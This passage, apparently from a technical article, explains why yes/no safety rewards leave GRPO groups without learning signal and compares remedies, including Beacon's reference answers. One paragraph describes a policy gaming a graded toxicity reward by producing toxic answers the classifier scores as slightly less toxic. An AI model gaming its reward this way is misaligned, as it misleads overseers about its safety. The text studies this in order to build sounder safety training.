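| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |

When only one of the eight answers in a group is safe, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect. But if safe answers to a prompt are very rare, even four times as many samples will seldom produce one.

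The formula is symmetrical, so a policy that is safe 95% of the time also gets mixed groups only 34% of the time. This case is more relevant to toxicity because most model outputs are harmless. Surana and colleagues measured a 4.2% risk of a score above 0.5 for GPT-2. If every prompt carried that risk, a cut-off at 0.5 would leave 71% of groups of eight without any signal, even before training had removed any abuse.

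Real prompts differ widely in risk, which makes mixed groups even rarer. In the safer of Lee and colleagues' two cut-off runs, Qwen3Guard flagged 12.4% of answers in the second half of training as harmful. If that risk were the same for every prompt and Jev gave the same verdicts as Qwen3Guard, about 65% of groups would have been mixed. The actual figure over the whole run was 8%. The policy must have been consistently safe on some prompts and consistently unsafe on others, or Jev must have passed many of the answers that Qwen3Guard flagged as harmful, and probably both happened.

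Chen and colleagues found a second problem. On difficult prompts, the unsafe answers remained common and became more varied as training went on. They blame the entropy bonus, an extra reward for variety that some versions of GRPO include. If all reachable answers are unsafe and earn the same reward, only the KL charge and this bonus still affect the policy, and the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{a},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\beta_H}$$

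where $\beta_H$ is the weight of the bonus. In their experiments both weights were 1, so $a$ is ½. Two unsafe answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% would then move to 67% and 33%.

This result depends on safe answers having a negligible probability. If the model also gave a safe answer a probability of 1%, and the two unsafe answers shared the rest in the same proportions, the same formula would raise the safe answer's probability to 7%. More variety can therefore help a policy find a safe answer, provided the model already gives that answer a noticeable probability.

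### Restoring the signal

A graded reward is the simplest way to avoid ties, and *What Broke & Why* recommends one for hard problems where every attempt fails. It also warns that policies can exploit graded rewards that only loosely track the real goal. For example, a policy could get a higher reward by writing toxic answers that the classifier scores as slightly less toxic, without ever writing a harmless one.

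Other methods keep the yes/no reward and change which groups the policy learns from. *EP-GRPO* (2026) divides these methods into those that filter or resample uninformative groups, those that rebalance the tasks, and those that alter the advantages. The Qwen team used filtering. Before training, they generated eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This saves computing time but also removes the prompts on which the model always fails.

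He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, altered the advantages instead. In their experiments on mathematics, 28% to 45% of training batches had no signal. Their method adds invented rewards to a group with no signal before calculating the average and standard deviation. If eight answers all earn 0 and the method adds one reward of 0.1, each answer gets an advantage of about −0.35, which makes the policy less likely to repeat those answers. Accuracy rose by 4 to 6 percentage points, but the invented rewards contain no information about what a better answer would look like.

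That limitation may matter more for safety. Chen and colleagues tried three other methods for avoiding lost signals on Qwen3-8B, and none did better than ordinary GRPO. Their own method, Beacon, gives the policy an example to imitate. It combines four changes:

- For each harmful prompt, the policy also trains on a safe reference answer, by ordinary next-token prediction.
- In each group, training keeps the answers with the most extreme advantages and drops the middle quarter, or two answers in eight.
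- A reward model supplies graded scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmful prompts only safety counts. On harmless ones the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three, so a safe but useless refusal can't earn full marks.
- An extra KL charge applies only to harmless prompts, where the policy has little reason to change.

The next table gives their results for Qwen3-8B as percentages. The average error combines the harmful answer rates on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on XSTest. ThinkSafe is a supervised method, and its training data supplied Beacon's reference answers.

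| Method | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Average error | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 76.1 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 78.1 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 78.4 |
| Beacon | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 80.6 |

Beacon's error rate was 1.9% according to human raters and 2.1% according to GPT-6. It also had the lowest average error on the three other models in the main comparison, although its error on one of them, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, was still 16.3%.

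Most of the improvement over GRPO may come from the reference answers, since ThinkSafe achieved much of it without reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues removed Beacon's parts one at a time, but the published figures are hard to interpret. One version refused 14.4% of the XSTest requests and reportedly had an average error of 2.36%. Those refusals alone would add 3.6 points to an average of four benchmarks, so either the average leaves them out or one of the numbers is wrong. They also didn't test Beacon with a yes/no reward, so the contribution of the graded scores is unknown.

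For a toxicity penalty, reference answers would be most useful on prompts that almost always lead to abuse. A developer could write a civil continuation for each prompt, or sample many continuations and have people choose one. The policy could then learn from this example even when every continuation in a group gets the maximum penalty. Because a person would have written or chosen the example, its quality would not depend on the toxicity classifier.
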